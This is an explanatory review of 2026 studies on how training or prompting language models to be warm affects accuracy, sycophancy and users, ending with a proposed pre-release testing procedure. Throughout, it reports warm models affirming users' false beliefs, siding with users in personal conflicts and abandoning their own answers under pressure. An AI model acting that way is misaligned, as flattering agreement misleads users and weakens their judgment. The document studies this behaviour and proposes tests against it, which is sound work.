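In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) started with 1,617 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy and informal wording, and instructed it to keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded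 warmer than the originals.

All the models then answered 125 questions about conspiracy theories and disinformation and 500 from each of three other tests. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. The warm models made more errors on every test:

| Test | Average rise in error rate |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 points |
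| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 points |

Overall, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by an average of 7.4 points, so the rises of 10 to 30 points mentioned in the paper's abstract weren't typical. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's page about the study (2026), most models say that coughing doesn't prevent a heart attack, while a warm model might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

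#### Sad users and false beliefs

The researchers also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and agrees.

| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 points |
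| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Each figure compares the warm models with the originals on the same messages. The figures come from several analyses, so the small difference between the last two rows means little. The original models also made more errors when messages included false beliefs, but the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm those beliefs.

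#### Whether warmth was the cause

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers checked whether something other than warmth explained the rise in errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but correcting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

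The most important check used the same conversations but with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o trained on these replies did about as well as the original models or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The first version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included cold versions of only Qwen and Llama, so adding GPT-4o strengthens the result.

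Asking for warmth in a system prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect, but it still lowered Qwen's score by up to 14 points and Llama 70B's by up to 12 when users stated a false belief.

#### A challenge to the result

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the experiment also needed models trained on the same conversations in their original tone. Shi and colleagues trained versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, each with about 8 billion parameters, on 15,870 conversations from the same source. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original wording and 5.9 points after training on warm wording, across the three models and the tests of general knowledge, common falsehoods and medicine.

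This is good evidence that further training can make small models less accurate, whatever the tone of the training. It doesn't explain the earlier results for larger models, whose cold versions were trained on the same conversations and kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations, so their models may have lost more knowledge during training.

In a second experiment, they used 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions. Warm training now changed accuracy on those three tests by no more than 3 points. However, all three models did worse on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure:

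| Model | Honesty before training | After warm training | After training with a tone to suit each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 68% | 55% | 62% |

The honesty test has only 125 questions, so chance could explain Qwen's fall, but Llama's is too large for that. A model can apparently keep its knowledge and still become less likely to state it. The models in the last column learned to be direct about mathematics, firm when users wanted agreement, professional about medicine and warm in emotional support. They were more honest than the uniformly warm models but generally less empathetic.

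#### What this means for commercial models

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher acknowledge that their results may not carry over to commercial chatbots. Developers may use more sophisticated training, and users may rarely combine a factual question with personal disclosures and signs of emotion. But a companion app might train on far more emotional conversations than the experiment used. Of the five models, only GPT-4o came from a leading commercial chatbot, and it is now old. The experiment shows that warmth can reduce accuracy, but a high warmth score for a current Claude, GPT or Gemini model is not evidence that the model is less accurate.

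### Side effects of style instructions

Changing a model's tone can also affect other parts of its style. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* took 13 common style words, such as "friendly", "professional" and "curious", from 125 papers on chatbots. It asked eight models to adopt one style at a time and used a judge model to compare each answer with a neutral one of similar length.

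In everyday conversation, six of the eight models became less professional when asked to be friendly. Gemma 4 31B's friendly answers were more professional than its answers without that request in only 16% of comparisons (no effect would give 50%). Across all models and styles, about 56% of unrequested traits shifted at least 10 percentage points from 50%, and by more than chance would explain.

The effects also depend on which trait the prompt requests. For example, asking for helpful answers made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing answers made them less helpful, so testing one instruction doesn't show what the other would do.

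The researchers then tried to restore a trait that had weakened, or reduce one that had grown, without losing the requested style. All four methods had a cost:

| Method | Change in the requested trait | Improvement in the other trait |
|---|---|---|
| Mention both traits in the prompt ("friendly but professional") | -13.5 points | +28.5 points |
| Steer the model's internal calculations | -21.9 points | +19.2 points |
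| Train on example answers | -22.1 points | +26.6 points |
| Train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers | -26.9 points | +29.8 points |

Prompting had the smallest side effects and is the easiest method to try, though it was tested on all eight models and the other methods on only six. The side effects varied a lot between pairs of traits. Llama's answers became much less curious when researchers tried to make them more informative, while one Gemma model became more efficient without seeming any less expert.

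Part of this trade-off probably comes from what "friendly" and "professional" mean. Friendly answers contained more reassurance and words like "wonderful" and "lovely". When the instruction also asked for professionalism, the model used fewer of these words, and its answers seemed more professional but less friendly. A judge that treats "lovely" as both a sign of friendliness and a lapse in professionalism will always find some conflict between the two. Warmth and accuracy don't conflict in meaning, because a warm answer can also be correct.

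### A friendly and a direct navigation chatbot

Warmth doesn't always lead to worse results. In *Mind the Style* (2026), Derner, Kučera and colleagues asked 470 people in the United States to find an embassy on a map of a fictional city. One group used a friendly chatbot and another used a direct one. Both chatbots were based on GPT-4.1 and followed the same route. A third group clicked through written directions. Everyone had eight minutes to choose from 15 numbered buildings.

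| | Friendly chatbot | Direct chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 155 | 157 |
| Satisfaction (scale from 19 to 133) | 101.9 | 95.9 |
| Found the embassy | 76% | 62% |

The friendly chatbot did better on both measures, but its tone may not be the reason. Its system prompt told it to repeat the directions patiently if the user got confused and to make sure they understood. The direct chatbot's prompt did not include these instructions, called for "curt" replies and forbade it to suggest clarifications. Some users of the friendly chatbot may therefore have succeeded because they got more help. Giving both chatbots the same rules for handling confusion would isolate the effect of tone.

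The group with written directions had the highest success rate. Derner and colleagues suggest that a conversation adds effort when simple instructions would do. The comparison was also uneven because the written directions included details, such as which of several churches was the right one, that the chatbots could give only if the user asked.

Satisfaction was a poor guide to success. People who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied with the conversation than those who didn't. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied than others but less likely to find the embassy. A developer that surveyed only satisfaction could easily miss a change that made its chatbot less useful.

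### How agreement affects users

A chatbot can also influence how people judge their own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done.

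People whose chatbot took their side rated themselves as more in the right than the other group did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

Another experiment tested the effects of tone and agreement separately. Participants imagined being in someone else's conflict and read a reply that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends, but agreement strongly affected both. A colder tone is therefore unlikely to protect users if the reply still takes their side.

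The study measured intentions rather than what people later did. It also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from the disapproving replies. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a later experiment with 1,099 people that did use a neutral chatbot. After a single conversation, people whose chatbot agreed with them were no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict than people who used the neutral one. Blaming someone else is not quite the opposite of admitting fault, but the result suggests the choice of comparison matters.

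#### Three weeks of agreement

The main trial by Ibrahim and colleagues lasted three weeks and involved 1,364 people. Some talked about personal matters every other day with an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone and formatting, so they were meant to differ only in how they responded to users' views.

People who used the agreeing chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the neutral one. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, though both groups spent about as much time with other people. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers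 had planned this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated.

### Why some users want it

In a separate test, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and chose one to keep talking to. The agreeing chatbot was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to mention objective advice.

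These preferences give developers a reason to take warmth seriously. Someone who has had a terrible week may want comfort more than information, and feeling understood is a real benefit. Bluntness can also put users off. Users who thought GPT-5 cold asked OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. A colder tone doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, the cold versions of Qwen and GPT-4o were about as accurate as the originals.

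The case against giving users what they prefer is strongest when they can't see the downside. Participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often described the chatbot that agreed with them as "objective" or "fair". A user who picks it for honest advice is making a different choice from one who knowingly wants cheering up.

Much of the dispute is resolved if developers treat warmth and agreement as separate traits. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

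Shi and colleagues tested a simpler option, a prompt that asked for warmth only when the content was emotional. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 73% to 62% when a prompt asked for warmth everywhere, but the selective prompt gave the best score of the eight they tried. None of the prompts came close to eliminating sycophancy. Even with the best one, the model gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time in a test designed to provoke it.

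### Testing a change of tone before release

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on model style, recommends that tests of a persona change also measure factual accuracy and agreement with users' beliefs, in the field where people will use the model. General benchmarks are not enough, because most of the warm models passed them but made more mistakes elsewhere.

Suppose a developer has trained a warmer version of its model. It could send both versions the same 500 questions with known answers, each in four forms. The results might look like this invented example:

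| User's message | Errors, old version | Errors, new version | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| Question and sadness | 21% | 27% | 6 points |
| Question and false belief | 30% | 39% | 9 points |
| Question, sadness and false belief | 31% | 43% | 12 points |

Testing only the plain questions would make the new tone look almost harmless. With 500 questions, the margin of error on each rise is about 5 or 6 points, so the 2-point rise could be chance, but the 9-point and 12-point rises almost certainly aren't. A fifth form of the questions should include a correct belief, because a model could do well on the false beliefs just by disagreeing with everyone.

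If errors rise after a model is trained to be warmer, the developer can train another copy on the same conversations in their original tone. If that copy's errors rise by a similar amount, that would point to the training data or method, and changing the tone wouldn't fix the problem. If only the warm copy gets worse, the developer could limit warmth to emotional conversations or add training examples that correct users in a friendly way.

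The developer should also score the full list of style traits, because an update meant to add warmth may make answers less professional. If the model gives personal advice, the tests should include conflicts where the user is clearly at fault. Cheng and colleagues think regulators could require such audits before release.

The last step is a trial that measures what users achieve as well as what they like. For a navigation app, the trial would count how many people reach the right building. For personal advice, it could ask users some weeks later whether they made amends after a quarrel. The developer should decide in advance how large a rise in errors would stop the release, since any rise will be easier to excuse if the new tone is popular.
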